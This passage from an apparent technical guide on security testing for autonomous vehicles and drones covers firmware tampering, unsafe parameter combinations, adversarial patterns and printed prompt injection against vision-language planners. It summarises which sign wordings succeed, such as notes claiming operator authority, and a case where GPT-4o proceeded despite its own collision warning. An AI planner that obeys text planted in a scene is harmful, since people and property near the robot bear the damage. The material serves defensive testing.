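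These protections work only if someone has switched them on. The *Energy Sector Incident Report* (2026) from CERT Polska, one of Poland's national incident response teams, describes attacks on at least 30 Polish wind and solar farms on 29 December 2025. The attackers damaged the controllers that link each site's substation to the grid operator. At most of the farms, they logged in with default credentials and installed corrupted firmware, which made the controllers restart endlessly. The farms kept generating electricity, but the grid operators lost contact with them.

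These were ordinary industrial controllers, but the same signature check would protect an edge AI device. Only the newest of the four firmware versions in use could verify signatures, and nobody had enabled the feature. Engineers would have found the problem by trying to load a harmless unsigned file on a spare controller set up like those in the field. According to CERT Polska, attackers could have bypassed the check even if it had been on, because of a flaw that the manufacturer fixed in a later version. The test might have missed that flaw, so engineers also needed to compare their firmware versions with published vulnerabilities.

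### Checks on single values and combinations

A signed but harmful file passes every signature check, so the vehicle also has to check the values in the file. The simplest method is a range check. Suppose the yard vehicle accepts any stop distance from 1 m to 10 m. The 2 m setting passes at any speed but is safe only at low speed, because braking at 1.5 m/s² takes 2² / (2 × 1.5) = 1.33 m from 2 m/s and 3 m from 3 m/s.

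Raising the minimum to 4 m would reject the dangerous setting, but it would also prevent a safe short distance for slow work in a narrow loading bay. A check across parameters avoids this by testing the stop distance d against the top speed v, the braking rate a and the time t that the vehicle takes to detect an obstacle and start braking:

d ≥ vt + v² / (2a).

With t = 0.3 s, the vehicle needs 1.93 m to stop from 2 m/s and 3.9 m from 3 m/s. At 3 m/s with the 2 m setting, it would travel 0.9 m before braking and hit the obstacle at about 2.4 m/s.

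| Stop distance | Top speed | Stored braking rate | Range checks | Check across parameters | Actually safe? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 m | 3 m/s | 1.5 m/s² | Accept | Accept (needs 3.9 m) | Yes |
| 2 m | 2 m/s | 1.5 m/s² | Accept | Accept (needs 1.93 m) | Yes |
| 2 m | 3 m/s | 1.5 m/s² | Accept | Reject (needs 3.9 m) | No |
| 2 m | 3 m/s | 4.5 m/s² | Accept | Accept (needs 1.9 m) | No |

In the bottom row, the attacker has also raised the stored braking rate to three times what the brakes can achieve. The dangerous distance then passes the check because the check uses the false braking rate. Designers can protect the braking rate more strictly than ordinary settings, or have the vehicle measure it during routine stops. The check must also run when any of these values changes, because otherwise an attacker could leave the stop distance at 2 m and raise the speed limit.

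PX4, another open-source autopilot, has a similar problem. *UAV Resilience Against Stealthy Attacks* (Amorim, Taylor and colleagues, 2025) describes a limit on how fast the drone may pitch (tip forwards or backwards). The default is 220 degrees per second, and an operator may raise it to 1,800. Earlier researchers found that when two other pitch settings were high, a rate of 221 degrees per second crashed the drone. An attacker could therefore cause a crash with a series of authenticated, correctly formatted commands, each within its permitted range.

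Amorim and colleagues place a monitor between the radio and the autopilot to check each command against the drone's other settings and current state. In simulation, it detected all three of their example attacks. The monitor increased the average message delay by about 0.25 ms. Isolating the network software so that an intruder could not bypass the monitor added more delay, raising the PX4 autopilot's from about 1 ms to 6.7 ms.

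Their sample formula for the pitch limit multiplies three settings together to get the highest permitted rate, but one of those settings is zero by default, so the formula would reject every positive rate unless that setting was changed. A control run with harmless changes would reveal this. A strict check can also block an unusual command that a skilled operator needs. Amorim and colleagues give the example of releasing a parachute during a climb to avoid a head-on crash.

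Prompts have no numerical range to check. A signature can show that the text has not changed since approval, but testers have to run the planner to find out how a new prompt affects its decisions. After every change, they can replay a fixed set of scenes and compare the planner's decisions with the approved ones. This will expose a lost rule only if one of the scenes depends on that rule. For example, a scene containing a sign with a written order can test a rule about how to treat such orders.

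### Searching for dangerous combinations

Designers cannot write a check for a combination of settings that nobody knows is dangerous. Researchers look for such combinations by fuzzing, which means automatically running software with many varied inputs. RVFuzzer (2019) looked for the safe range of each drone setting separately. PGFuzz (2021) varied settings and commands at random and checked whether the drone broke written rules for its behavior. It showed, for example, that an attacker could make ArduPilot release the parachute while the drone was climbing, which the documentation rules out.

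Wang, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *RouthSearch*, searched for dangerous combinations of three controller gains. The proportional gain kₚ responds to the current error, the integral gain kᵢ to the accumulated error, and the derivative gain k_d to how fast the error is changing. ArduPilot's documented ranges allow about 6 million combinations of the three, and a simulated flight to test one can take hundreds of seconds. Control theory narrows the search. In a simplified model with constants a₁ and a₂ that depend on the drone, the system is stable if kₚ + a₁, k_d + a₂ and kᵢ are all positive and

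(kₚ + a₁)(k_d + a₂) > kᵢ.

For a fixed kₚ, the boundary between stable and unstable combinations is a straight line. In real flight software, noise and the demands of each flight mode distort this line. Wang and colleagues therefore simulate flights near the boundary and trace it in small steps, which is much quicker than testing every combination.

Wang and colleagues tested RouthSearch on eight flight modes of ArduPilot and PX4. On average, 92.0% of the combinations it marked as dangerous really were, and it missed 15.3% of the dangerous ones. In 48 hours, it found an average of 3,853 dangerous combinations per flight mode, compared with 449 for PGFuzz. RouthSearch is therefore much better for mapping a dangerous region, but the counts overstate its advantage in finding separate bugs, because many combinations fail for the same reason. Wang and colleagues describe three bugs, one of which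 PGFuzz also found in two of its three runs.

Two of the bugs disable fallbacks. In the first, a drone told to return home circled its launch point and never landed when its gains were 0.1, 0.8 and 0.4, all within ArduPilot's documented ranges. The software begins the landing only when the drone is close enough to the landing point, and the unstable drone never got there. In the second, with gains of 0.1, 0.8 and 0.8, the drone kept circling in the mode that should stop it. That mode also ignores the pilot's controls. Ordinary flight tests could miss both bugs, so testers should trigger every fallback after a change to the gains.

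*RisConFix* tries to repair bad settings during flight. Han, Yu and colleagues (2025) connected a language model to a monitor that checks for crashes, loss of thrust, stalled flights and large deviations from the route. When it detects a problem, the model proposes new settings within the recommended ranges, and the system uploads them to the drone. In simulated ArduPilot flights with 1,421 bad configurations, the system repaired 97% using DeepSeek, with an average of 1.17 attempts per successful repair, and 82% using Qwen, with an average of 2.91.

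These results are good for accidental mistakes but weak evidence of protection from an attacker, who could send the bad settings again after each repair. The monitor reacts only after a deviation has exceeded 10 m for more than 10 consecutive readings, but the yard vehicle has just 2 m of free space. Han and colleagues report the number of repairs but not how long they took. The repair system also needs permission to change safety settings while the drone is moving, so an intruder who took control of it could make the same changes. For the yard vehicle, stopping and restoring the last approved settings would be safer.

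### When software applies a valid change wrongly

Even an authorised change to a safe value can cause a failure if one part of the software uses the new value while another still uses the old one. Liang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Mission (Im)Possible*, used a system of AI agents to look for such faults in PX4 and ArduPilot, and found 105 previously unknown logic flaws.

A flaw in PX4 can stop a drone from continuing its mission if an operator changes the home altitude during flight. PX4 can store the height of a waypoint, a point on the route, relative to home. Suppose home is at 100 m and the waypoint is 30 m above it, at 130 m. If the operator changes the home altitude to 110 m, the software that checks for arrival now uses 140 m as the target height, but the navigation software still sends the drone to 130 m. PX4 therefore never registers the arrival, and the drone stays near the waypoint.

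A test that looks only for crashes would pass this flight, because nothing has crashed. Liang and colleagues solve this problem by predicting the failure before the test. One agent reads the code that a command affects and proposes a specific flaw. Another writes a test and runs it in a simulator. A third reads the flight log and checks whether the predicted behaviour occurred. For the home-altitude flaw, it would check whether the drone held its old height while the mission failed to advance.

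The agents proposed 428 flaws. The system set aside 235 because checking them required particular hardware, and tested the other 193. The log-reading agent rejected 46 and reported 147. Human experts then removed 40 false reports and merged two pairs of duplicates, which left 105.

In a separate trial on 25 logs with flaws and 25 without, the log-reading agent caught 19 flaws and raised 3 false alarms. Without the predictions, it caught 18 but raised 11 false alarms. An older detector that looks for unusual movement caught 4 and raised 15 false alarms. Since the agent missed 6 of 25 known flaws, some of the 46 proposals it rejected may have been real.

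Eight of the 105 flaws prevent a safeguard from being enforced properly. For example, PX4 checks a mission against the geofence when an operator uploads the mission, but does not reliably recheck it when the operator adds a no-fly zone. The drone accepts the new zone and then flies through it. Another flaw lets an operator move the drone's home point into a no-fly zone, and the return-home fallback then takes the drone there. In a third case, the drone switched to hold mode after a pause command but continued towards the next waypoint.

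An acknowledgement from the software is therefore poor evidence that a change has taken effect. Testers should close part of the yard while the yard vehicle is on a route through that part, then watch where the vehicle goes. Liang and colleagues worked only in simulation and did not study attacks on sensors, but anyone who can send valid commands could exploit flaws like these.

### Changes in memory and corrupted weights

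When the yard vehicle starts, it copies its settings and model from storage into working memory. An intruder who alters the copy in memory leaves the stored files intact, so checking those files again will not reveal the change. The vehicle has to compare the values in use with the signed ones. If it does this once a second, it can travel 3 m between checks. Engineers can test this comparison by using a debugging tool to change the stop distance in memory at random moments while the vehicle runs on a test bench.

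A model is harder to check because it may contain millions of weights, the numbers it learned during training. A bit flip changes one binary digit of a weight. In a common 8-bit format, flipping the top bit turns a weight of 3 into −125. In the standard 32-bit format, one flip can turn 0.5 into about 1.7 × 10³⁸. Compressing each weight to 8 bits therefore limits the damage from any one flip but does not eliminate it.

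Research on bit-flip attacks has found that a small number of carefully chosen flips can ruin a network's accuracy, while the same number of random flips usually has little effect. Testers who corrupt weights at random will learn how well the model tolerates hardware faults but little about how it would withstand an attacker, so they should also corrupt the weights that affect the output most.

Repeated checksums of the weights in memory can detect any such change, but they take processor time. If the vehicle completes a full check once a minute, it could travel 180 m with a corrupted model. Regularly running the model on a few stored images with known answers takes less processor time. This detects general damage but may miss a change that affects only one kind of object. Testers should measure both methods under full load.

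An attacker can also disturb the code that chooses the fallback. In *Glitch in the Sky*, Hsiao, Li and colleagues (2026) studied brief hardware faults in PX4's fail-safe code. These faults could occur long after the drone has passed its start-up checks. In one simulation, 1,363 of 26,976 faults (about 5%) changed the response to an emergency battery level in a way an attacker could exploit. In physical tests on a development board, the most common change was that the code chose no action.

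Hsiao and colleagues then simulated a whole drone and forced the fail-safe code to choose no action. After losing its radio signal or reaching a critical battery level, the drone hovered instead of returning home. It still landed at the emergency battery level, probably because other code gave landing a higher priority. A test of the fail-safe code alone would have suggested that the attack could also prevent the emergency landing.

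In the 2017 Triton attack, intruders changed the memory of a refinery safety controller that was meant to shut down equipment when conditions became dangerous. According to the US Department of Justice, which announced charges in 2022, the intruders designed the malware to disable the safety system while the system appeared to work normally. The fail-safe did shut the refinery down twice, but only because the attackers had made a mistake and their malware caused a fault.

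The controller had a physical key switch that could block new programs, but staff had left it in the position that allowed them. A simple inspection would have found this. Engineers could also have tried to load a harmless program onto a spare controller with the switch in each position, and compared the program in memory with the approved copy. The yard vehicle's independent emergency stop needs the same tests if it contains software that someone can change.

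### Staged release and rollback

In a staged release, the operator installs new settings on one vehicle, then a few more, and finally the whole fleet. This limits how many vehicles a harmful change can reach before someone notices, but rare dangers may not appear during the trial. Suppose an obstacle appears close enough to expose the 2 m stop distance once in every 100 vehicle-days. In a week, one vehicle has about a 7% chance of meeting such an obstacle (1 − 0.99⁷), and ten vehicles have about a 50% chance. Putting a dummy in front of the first vehicle would expose the problem on the first day. A staged release gives no protection against an attacker who can send settings directly to every vehicle.

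Rollback, restoring an earlier version after a bad update, conflicts with the version counter that blocks old files. The operator can resolve this by re-signing the earlier settings under a new version number. The vehicle should still check the restored values against its current hardware and speed. If the operator re-signed the 2 m file in a hurry, the version counter would accept it, but the check across parameters should reject it.

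Recovery needs a separate test. CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* (2026) describes an attack on a Polish plant that heats the homes of about 50,000 people. According to plant staff, the intruder stopped the industrial controllers and locked them with a password. A steam turbine and the water treatment system shut down. Maintenance was under way, so the plant's operators at first blamed a contractor's mistake. They reset the controllers and reloaded the programs from backups, and customers did not lose heat or electricity.

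The reset also erased the controllers' logs. The operators began restoring the controllers at about 7:30 a.m., but the intruder was still active in the network until about 10:10 and could have attacked the restored controllers again. A recovery drill on a spare controller could have exposed both problems. Testers would lock the controller without saying why, then record whether staff save the logs, cut off outside access and check the backup before they reload it. The intruder had reached the plant's network through another controller that still had its default password. CERT Polska recommends that penetration tests, in which security specialists try to break in, include the private mobile network that connected this controller.

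## Tests with deceptive inputs

A misleading sign propped against a container gets past the yard vehicle's integrity check and its cross-checks between sensors. A sensor-health check for problems such as frozen frames or dirt on the lens also detects no fault, because the camera is working normally. The error arises later, when the software interprets the image or selects an action.

Inspecting the camera would reveal tampering such as a scratched lens, but not a misleading sign. *Scratched Lenses, Shifted Depth* (2026) describes a test on a stereo camera, which measures distance by comparing the pictures from two lenses. With a scratch on one lens, the camera reported a surface about 2 m away when the real one was 21 m away.

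Deceptive inputs include patterns, fake objects and written instructions. A pattern can make the software misclassify an object or misjudge its distance. A fake object, such as a counterfeit road sign, can make the system respond to a rule or an obstacle that does not exist. A written instruction can make a vision-language model, which processes images and text together, carry out a stranger's order.

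Liu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents*, group these attacks differently. They class a patterned patch as corrupted sensing, separate from a sign that the system reads correctly but wrongly treats as a command. This distinction is useful for choosing a defence, because better perception may fix a misread pattern but doesn't help when the model has already read the text correctly.

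### Traffic signs on commercial cars

Researchers have known since at least 2017 that stickers can stop a recognition model from detecting a traffic sign, but they had tested mostly academic models. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tried the attacks on four car models from best-selling US brands. Two of the cars recognise stop signs and three recognise 25 mph speed-limit signs, which gives five pairs of car and sign. The cars' software was secret, so the researchers used three published methods of hiding a sign to design patterns on two publicly available recognition models, and hoped that the patterns would also work on the cars. The five pairs, three methods and two public models made 30 combinations.

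The researchers drove each car towards the sign at 5 mph on an empty rooftop car park, three times per combination. In the control runs, the cars recognised every unaltered sign. An attack counted as successful only if the car failed to display the sign when the driver needed it, so missing the sign in a few camera frames was not enough.

Two of the 30 combinations succeeded in every run, both against the same car's stop-sign recognition, and the other 28 failed in every run. The overall success rate was therefore 6.67%, compared with the average of 51.6% that the original papers reported for attacks on unfamiliar models. One of the two successful methods had a success rate of only 18.9% in its original paper. The method with the best original result, 89.8%, failed on all four cars, although its inventors had reported success against a commercial car.

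Neither average would have shown that this one car was vulnerable. An attack can have a low success rate across the market and still work every time on one product, so manufacturers have to test their own. Three runs are also too few to rule out a vulnerability, because an attack that works half the time has a one in eight chance of failing all three.

### Why hiding a sign is harder than faking one

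Wang and colleagues found one likely reason for the low rate. They showed a sign to a stationary car for one to three seconds, removed it, waited for up to a minute and then drove past where it had stood. Three of the four cars still responded as if the sign were there. Ordinary object tracking keeps a detection for about three seconds at most, but these three kept it until they had passed the sign's position.

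This memory affects the two kinds of attack in opposite ways. Suppose a car has n independent chances to detect a sign as it approaches, and the attack succeeds at each with probability p. To hide a real sign, the attack has to succeed every time, because a single detection is enough for the car to remember it:

P(hide) = pⁿ.

To create a fake sign, the attack has to succeed only once:

P(fake) = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

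With n = 10, a hiding attack that works 90% of the time at each moment succeeds in 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 35% of approaches, while a faking attack that works 10% of the time at each moment succeeds in 1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 65%. For the same per-moment success rate p, faking succeeds at least as often as hiding, because pⁿ is at most p and 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ is at least p.

An average over all frames can therefore be badly misleading. If an attack always fails in the first half of the approach and always succeeds in the second, its average success rate is 50%, but against a car with this kind of memory, it would never hide a sign and would always create a fake one.

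In practice, p changes with distance. Wang and colleagues therefore divided the approach into k equal segments and measured the success rate fᵢ in each. If the car detects signs from distance d, travels at speed v and needs time t to remember one, it has d / (vt) chances to do so. The estimated rate for hiding is then

f₁^(d/kvt) × f₂^(d/kvt) × … × fₖ^(d/kvt).

An attack can fail overall because it works poorly at one range of distances. When the attacker had complete knowledge of the recognition model, one method to hide signs had an average success rate of 56.8%, but its estimated overall rate was 6.6% because it rarely worked between 5 and 10 m. A second method fell from 87.1% to 45.1%. When used to fake signs, the second method had an estimated success rate of 87.6%. Against models the attacker did not know, its estimated rates were 12.4% for hiding signs and 64.2% for faking them. The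 researchers calculated these figures from outdoor tests of academic models. They did not show fake signs to the four cars, so the danger fake signs pose to commercial cars is still a prediction.

The formulas also assume that the detection moments are independent, but consecutive frames look much alike. If the attack either succeeded at all ten moments or failed at all ten, both probabilities would equal p. The true probability is therefore probably between 35% and 90% in the hiding example, and between 10% and 65% in the faking example.

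Memory cannot explain all the results either, because the one car without it resisted every attack and the vulnerable car had it. The low test speed may also have helped the cars. A car takes about 13 s to cover the last 30 m before a sign at 5 mph, but only about 2 s at 30 mph. If the car has one chance per second to detect the sign, and the hiding attack defeats each chance with probability p = 0.9, the attack succeeds in 0.9¹³ ≈ 25% of slow approaches and 0.9² = 81% of fast ones. A car can therefore pass a sign test at 5 mph and still miss the same sign at 30 mph.

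### Patterns that change a distance

The University of Florida's *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (2026) reports that repeated patterns can make stereo cameras misjudge distance. Sara Rampazzi's team projected a checkerboard-like pattern onto the back of a vehicle. The driving system underestimated the distance to part of that vehicle by enough to trigger automatic braking. Other patterns can make an obstacle seem farther away. The team found the weakness in several sensors, conventional algorithms and AI models.

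A stereo camera finds the same detail in both pictures and measures how far it has shifted sideways. Nearer objects shift more. Suppose the yard vehicle has a stereo camera for which the distance in metres is 120 divided by the shift in pixels. A container 8 m away shifts by 15 pixels. If the container has stripes that repeat every 9 pixels, shifts of 6 and 24 pixels match equally well, because each lines up one stripe with its neighbour. The software may therefore report 120 / 6 = 20 m or 120 / 24 = 5 m. The 5 m reading would make the vehicle brake unnecessarily. If the software reports 20 m instead, the reported distance stays 2.5 times too large as the vehicle approaches. The camera would still report 12.5 m when the container was 5 m away, and the vehicle would not brake.

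The problem can also occur without a planned attack. The university gives stripes on a fence as an example, and corrugated containers have evenly spaced ridges. The system is therefore worth testing against ordinary yard surfaces before anyone prints a pattern.

Passing a test with one striped poster would be weak evidence of safety. *DepthVanish* (2025) reports that a small patch with a simple repeating pattern barely changed the estimated distance (7.1 m instead of 7 m), and then designs more structured patterns. The Florida team also found that a small, carefully placed pattern can be enough. *Cheating Stereo Matching in Full-scale* (2025) covers a whole object with a texture that blends it into the background. The texture caused missed obstacles and faulty path planning in a full set of driving-perception software.

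In *FlyTrap*, Xie, Fakih and colleagues (2025) attacked commercial drones that follow a person. Such a drone draws a box around its target in the camera image and moves to keep the box the same size. If the person walks away, the box shrinks and the drone flies closer. The researchers printed a pattern on an umbrella that makes the software draw a smaller box. If the pattern halves the box, a drone following at 10 m has to come within 5 m to restore the original size. The pattern keeps working as the drone approaches, so the drone flies closer still.

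The attack succeeded every time on a drone that the researchers built themselves, using tracking models they knew in full. They then tried it on the DJI Mini 4 Pro, DJI Neo and HoverAir X1 without knowing the software, and captured or crashed drones in their demonstrations. Replaying recorded video would have shown that the tracking box was the wrong size, but not that the drone would fly into an umbrella.

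### Written instructions in the scene

*CHAI* (Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues, 2025) studied signs with commands aimed at vision-language models. It tested GPT-4o and the smaller, openly available InternVL2.5 8B on three tasks. In the first, a drone had to choose an empty roof for an emergency landing, and the misleading sign was on a crowded or cluttered one. In the second, a driving system had to choose a manoeuvre, for instance while pedestrians crossed in front of the car. In the third, a drone had to find a particular police car, and the sign was on a decoy.

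One AI model proposed wordings for the signs, and an optimisation program chose among them and adjusted the colours. The researchers designed each sign to work on several images, then tested it on other images. They also printed signs to test on a small robotic vehicle while another vehicle blocked its way. The rates below are the percentages of images for which the targeted model gave the answer the attacker wanted.

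| Task | GPT-4o, no sign | GPT-4o, misleading sign | InternVL, no sign | InternVL, misleading sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone landing | 0% | 71.4% | 21.9% | 52.2% |
| Driving | 2.1% | 81.9% | 33.1% | 51.3% |
| Finding a police car | 0% | 91.0% | 15.0% | 66.5% |
| Robotic vehicle, sign on the obstacle | 4.3% | 87.8% | 17.4% | 54.3% |
| Robotic vehicle, sign beside the path | 4.3% | 92.5% | 17.4% | 42.1% |

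InternVL made the attacker's preferred driving decision in a third of cases without a sign, so the sign added only about 18 percentage points. GPT-4o almost never made these mistakes without a sign, probably because it is the more capable model, but it was more likely than InternVL to follow one. In one case, its response warned that the robotic vehicle might hit something if it moved forward, but still told the vehicle to proceed because the sign suggested this was safe.

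The robotic-vehicle rates come from photographs taken under varied conditions, so they measure the commands issued rather than actual collisions. A simulated drone landing came closer to testing the whole system. Without a sign, the drone chose the safe roof in every run. When a sign on the other roof labeled that roof safe, the drone went to that roof in 92% of runs.

The wording of the signs mattered most, but their appearance also made a difference. On the landing task, GPT-4o followed signs with well-chosen words 25.5% of the time in plain colours, and 72.8% after the program had adjusted the colours. It followed signs with poorly chosen words only 6.3% of the time, even with adjusted colours. Signs in Chinese, Spanish and a mixture of Spanish and English also worked, so testing only in the local language would miss some attacks.

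*Physical Prompt Injection Attacks on Large Vision–Language Models* (Ling, Hu and colleagues, 2026) assumes an attacker who does not know what the user has asked the system to do. Attacks using printed text still succeeded in 70% to 98% of simulated cases across ten models. On a real ground vehicle, they succeeded in over 80% of cases, despite motion blur and changes in distance, rotation and lighting.

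### Which wordings work, and why

Samarakoon, Muthugala and colleagues (2026), in *Physical Prompt Injection against VLM Planners for Robotic Manipulation*, compared wordings more systematically. They photographed a table with fruit, vegetables and three coloured baskets, and asked a model to plan a robot arm's next move. The correct plan was to put a fruit in the blue basket. A printed note on the table carried one of 20 misleading texts or a harmless greeting. They tested each text with three layouts, three versions of the operator's command and three models, repeating each combination ten times, for a total of 5,670 trials.

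The misleading notes succeeded in 27.0% of trials with GPT-4o, 29.4% with Gemini 2.5 Flash and 5.0% with Qwen3-VL-32B. The greeting never caused the attacker's outcome, so text alone was not the problem. The averages hide large differences between wordings:

| Type of note | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Qwen3-VL-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| An ordinary label, such as a collection point | 0% | 0% | 0% |
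| A new sorting rule | 0–20% | 0–38% | 0–6% |
| A claim to speak for the operator, system or safety staff | 57–80% | 63–80% | 6–13% |
| A direct contradiction of the command | 20–40% | 23–47% | 5–9% |

Each range covers the three versions of the command. All three models would have passed a test that used only ordinary labels. Notes with a new sorting rule worked only when the operator's command also contained one. A more detailed command therefore made GPT-4o and Gemini easier to mislead, perhaps because it contained a rule that the note could replace.

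The researchers also searched each model's explanation for references to the note. Almost every successful attack (99.9%) included one. The success rate is roughly the share of trials in which the model mentioned the note, multiplied by how often it then obeyed:

| Model | Mentioned the note | Obeyed it when mentioned | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 35.1% | 76.7% | 26.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 52.1% | 56.4% | 29.4% |
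| Qwen3-VL-32B | 24.2% | 20.7% | 5.0% |

GPT-4o often avoided the attack by saying nothing about the note. This matters for a planner that has to read signs, because an update that made the model more attentive to text might lead it to obey more notes, even if it were no more likely to follow the notes it noticed. The figures suggest a cause but don't prove it, since a model's written explanation may not reflect how it reached its answer.

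All of these trials used photographs, and none moved a robot arm. Liu and colleagues warn that judging a model by its text output alone overstates the physical risk, because for harm to occur the planner must also produce a workable plan and the robot must be able to carry it out. Newer models have replaced GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, so testers should use the rates to choose which wordings to try, then measure the model that their product runs.

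When several robots share a planner, a misleading sign seen by one can also affect the others. Nagaraja, Bagari and Bahsi (2026), in *When Prompts Control Robots*, simulated household robots that shared a planner based on GPT-4o-mini. The planner sent every robot's observations to the model in a single request, and misleading text in one robot's observations also changed what the others did. Sending a separate request for each robot reduced the effect but did not remove it. The researchers inserted the text directly instead of having a camera read it, so their attack success rates are an upper bound.

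### Signs the system should obey

A planner that ignores all text would pass every test described so far, but would also ignore a sign warning of a collapsed road. Chang, Xue and colleagues (2026) therefore tested helpful and misleading signs together in *If you're waiting for a sign... that might not be it!* The same words can help or mislead, since an instruction to turn right may guide a vehicle round a roadblock or lead it off a cliff.

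Researchers tested seven models, including GPT-5, on robot tasks and image editing. None reliably followed helpful signs while ignoring misleading ones, and some followed misleading signs more readily than helpful ones. Six existing defences blocked misleading signs but also blocked many useful ones.

An attacker can also benefit when a robot is too cautious. Li, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *The Shawshank Redemption of Embodied AI*, count it as harm when text on a wall stops a robot from doing its proper job. In simulation, their instructions caused harmful behaviour in 59% of cases with GPT-4o and 75% with Qwen3-VL. Instructions designed to block legitimate work cut successful planning by 57% and 77%. Two existing defences still let through 52% and 65% of the harmful instructions.

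Testers should therefore report two error rates: how often the system follows a sign it should ignore, and how often it ignores a sign it should follow. For the yard vehicle, they could put the same closure notice on an approved post at a blocked road and on a loose board beside an open road.

### Agreement across time and sensors

A system can wait for several detections before it acts on a sign. In the earlier example, a fake sign had a 10% chance of detection at each of ten moments. If the vehicle requires three detections, the attack's success rate falls from 65% to about 7%. But the rule also makes real signs easier to hide. If an attack has a 90% chance of hiding a real sign at each moment, the chance that the vehicle fails to act on the sign rises from 35% to about 93%.

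Designers can avoid this trade-off by requiring more detections for some signs than for others. The yard vehicle could slow down after detecting a stop sign once but require several detections before accepting a sign that permits a higher speed. A fake stop sign would then delay the vehicle with a needless stop, but in a yard where the vehicle can stand still, that is safer than missing a real stop sign. Testers can check the rule by showing each sign in one frame, in several scattered frames and in every frame.

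Repeated detection does not protect against a printed object that deceives the software in every frame. Xie and colleagues designed their umbrella pattern to get past defences that look for inconsistencies, by making the false box move plausibly over time and fit the rest of the scene.

A different kind of sensor helps when the false information is physical. A laser scanner measures distance without matching stripes and would show that a picture of a person on a wall is flat, while a second camera would record the same stripes or picture. No extra sensor can expose a misleading written order, because the words are there.

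The Florida team corrected the distance calculation itself. For conventional algorithms, their software detects a repeated pattern and avoids choosing the wrong match. For AI models, they changed the model's design instead of just training it on more patterns. They tested both changes in simulation and with a real vehicle. The yard vehicle's testers could test a similar fix with stripes of several widths at known distances, and use plain surfaces to check that ordinary measurements have not become worse.

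### Separating instructions from observed text

The simplest way to protect a language model is to tell it to ignore text in the scene. Samarakoon and colleagues compared this with two other defences. In one, the same model checked the plan in a separate request. In the other, software covered all text in the picture before the model saw it.

| Defence | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Qwen3-VL-32B |
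|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.0% | 29.4% | 5.0% |
| Instruction to ignore text | 6.7% | 0.3% | 0% |
| Second check by the same model | 4.1% | 2.9% | 0% |
| Covering the text | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Covering the text would prevent the yard vehicle's planner from reading any closure notice. It looks perfect in the fruit-sorting test because that task did not require the robot to read. Instructing the model to ignore text would also make the planner miss closure notices, and even with that instruction, GPT-4o obeyed two of the notes every time when the operator's command stated the sorting rule.

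Chang and colleagues instead use one part of their system to interpret the scene and another to judge whether a sign is reliable enough to affect the plan. The system kept more than 95% of helpful signs, while only about 3% of misleading ones succeeded. Those are the best combined results among these studies, though signs designed to fool the part that judges reliability would be a harder test.

Burbano and colleagues point out that checking who wrote a sign works only where the system has a complete list of trusted authors, which it does not have on a public street. A freight yard comes closer to meeting this condition. Its operators could store a list of approved signs and their positions, and have the planner treat any other text only as a description of the scene. A worker's handwritten warning about a spill would not be on the list, so an unlisted sign should still be able to make the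 vehicle slow down or request help, but not give it permission to do anything.

### A final check on the action

The last defence is shielding, which rejects an unsafe command whatever the reason for it. *AIRGuard* (2026), which covers AI agents that use software tools, checks whether the task and the policy justify an action. A plausible explanation in the surrounding text is not enough. In the fruit-sorting task, a few lines of ordinary code could have rejected any basket other than the one the operator named. The note could not have affected this check because the code would not read it.

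On the yard vehicle, the check could reject any route outside the permitted area, any speed above 3 m/s and any movement towards an obstacle within 5 m. Testers should send forbidden commands directly to the check, bypassing the planner. If they rely on signs to produce these commands, the check will go untested whenever the planner resists the signs.

If the check relies on the camera for the distance to obstacles, stripes that cause errors in the camera's software will also make the check fail. The vehicle needs a laser or ultrasonic sensor to measure that distance. The check will also allow a harmful choice that breaks no rule, such as a detour to the wrong loading bay.

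### A test set for the yard vehicle

| Object in the scene | Correct response | What a wrong response reveals |
|---|---|---|
| Corrugated container or striped board in the path | Brakes at a true distance of 5 m | The distance measurement depends on a single method |
| Life-size picture of a person on a wall beside the path | Continues, or slows until another sensor shows a flat surface | The vision software has no second source |
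| Approved closure notice at a blocked road | Takes another route or stops | The defence also removes useful signs |
| Same notice on a loose board beside an open road | Slows or asks the operator | The planner trusts the words without checking where they are |
| Note claiming the operator's authority to ignore obstacles | Still brakes for the obstacle | Text can override the final check |
| Note directing the vehicle to a permitted but wrong bay | Keeps its assigned destination | Text can change the task without breaking a rule |
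| Greeting or advertisement | Carries on as normal | Any text disturbs the planner |

Testers should vary the wording, language, position, distance, angle and lighting of each sign, and include both ordinary labels and claims of authority. They should also repeat each trial. Samarakoon and colleagues used ten repeats per combination because the language models' answers varied even at the setting meant to minimise randomness.

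A fake sign can mislead people and other vehicles as easily as it can mislead the vehicle under test. Wang and colleagues placed their fake signs out of sight of public roads. In the yard, testers should count the signs before and after each session and delete any signs stored in the vehicle's memory.

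## Testing alerts and the people who receive them

The yard vehicle refers unlisted signs to its operator, and the scenario card requires an alert to reach the operator within 2 s of the start of a spoofing attack. That alert protects nobody until someone has read, understood and acted on it, so testers have to check how people respond to it as well as whether it arrives on time.

### Five steps, timed separately

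| Step | Ends when | Example of a failure | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raised | The vehicle creates the alert | The vehicle stops, but its software records the event as routine | Trigger every kind of alarm and check the alert's wording and priority |
| Delivered | The alert appears on the operator's screen | The radio link is down | Cut, delay and overload the link during an attack |
| Noticed | The operator acknowledges the alert | Someone has muted the sound | Send alerts at quiet times, at busy times and at night |
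| Understood | The operator can explain what is wrong | The operator blames a broken sensor | Pause the simulation and ask |
| Acted on | The operator completes the right action | Only an absent supervisor may close the yard | Have the operator carry out the action on the real controls |

The total time for an alert doesn't show which stage caused a delay. If the whole chain takes 60 s, the remedy depends on whether most of the delay came from the radio or the operator. An acknowledgement is weak evidence that the operator understood the alert, because people press the button to stop the noise. To check understanding, testers can ask the operator which reading is unreliable, which ones are still trustworthy and what the vehicle will do next.

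### When the network is down or hostile

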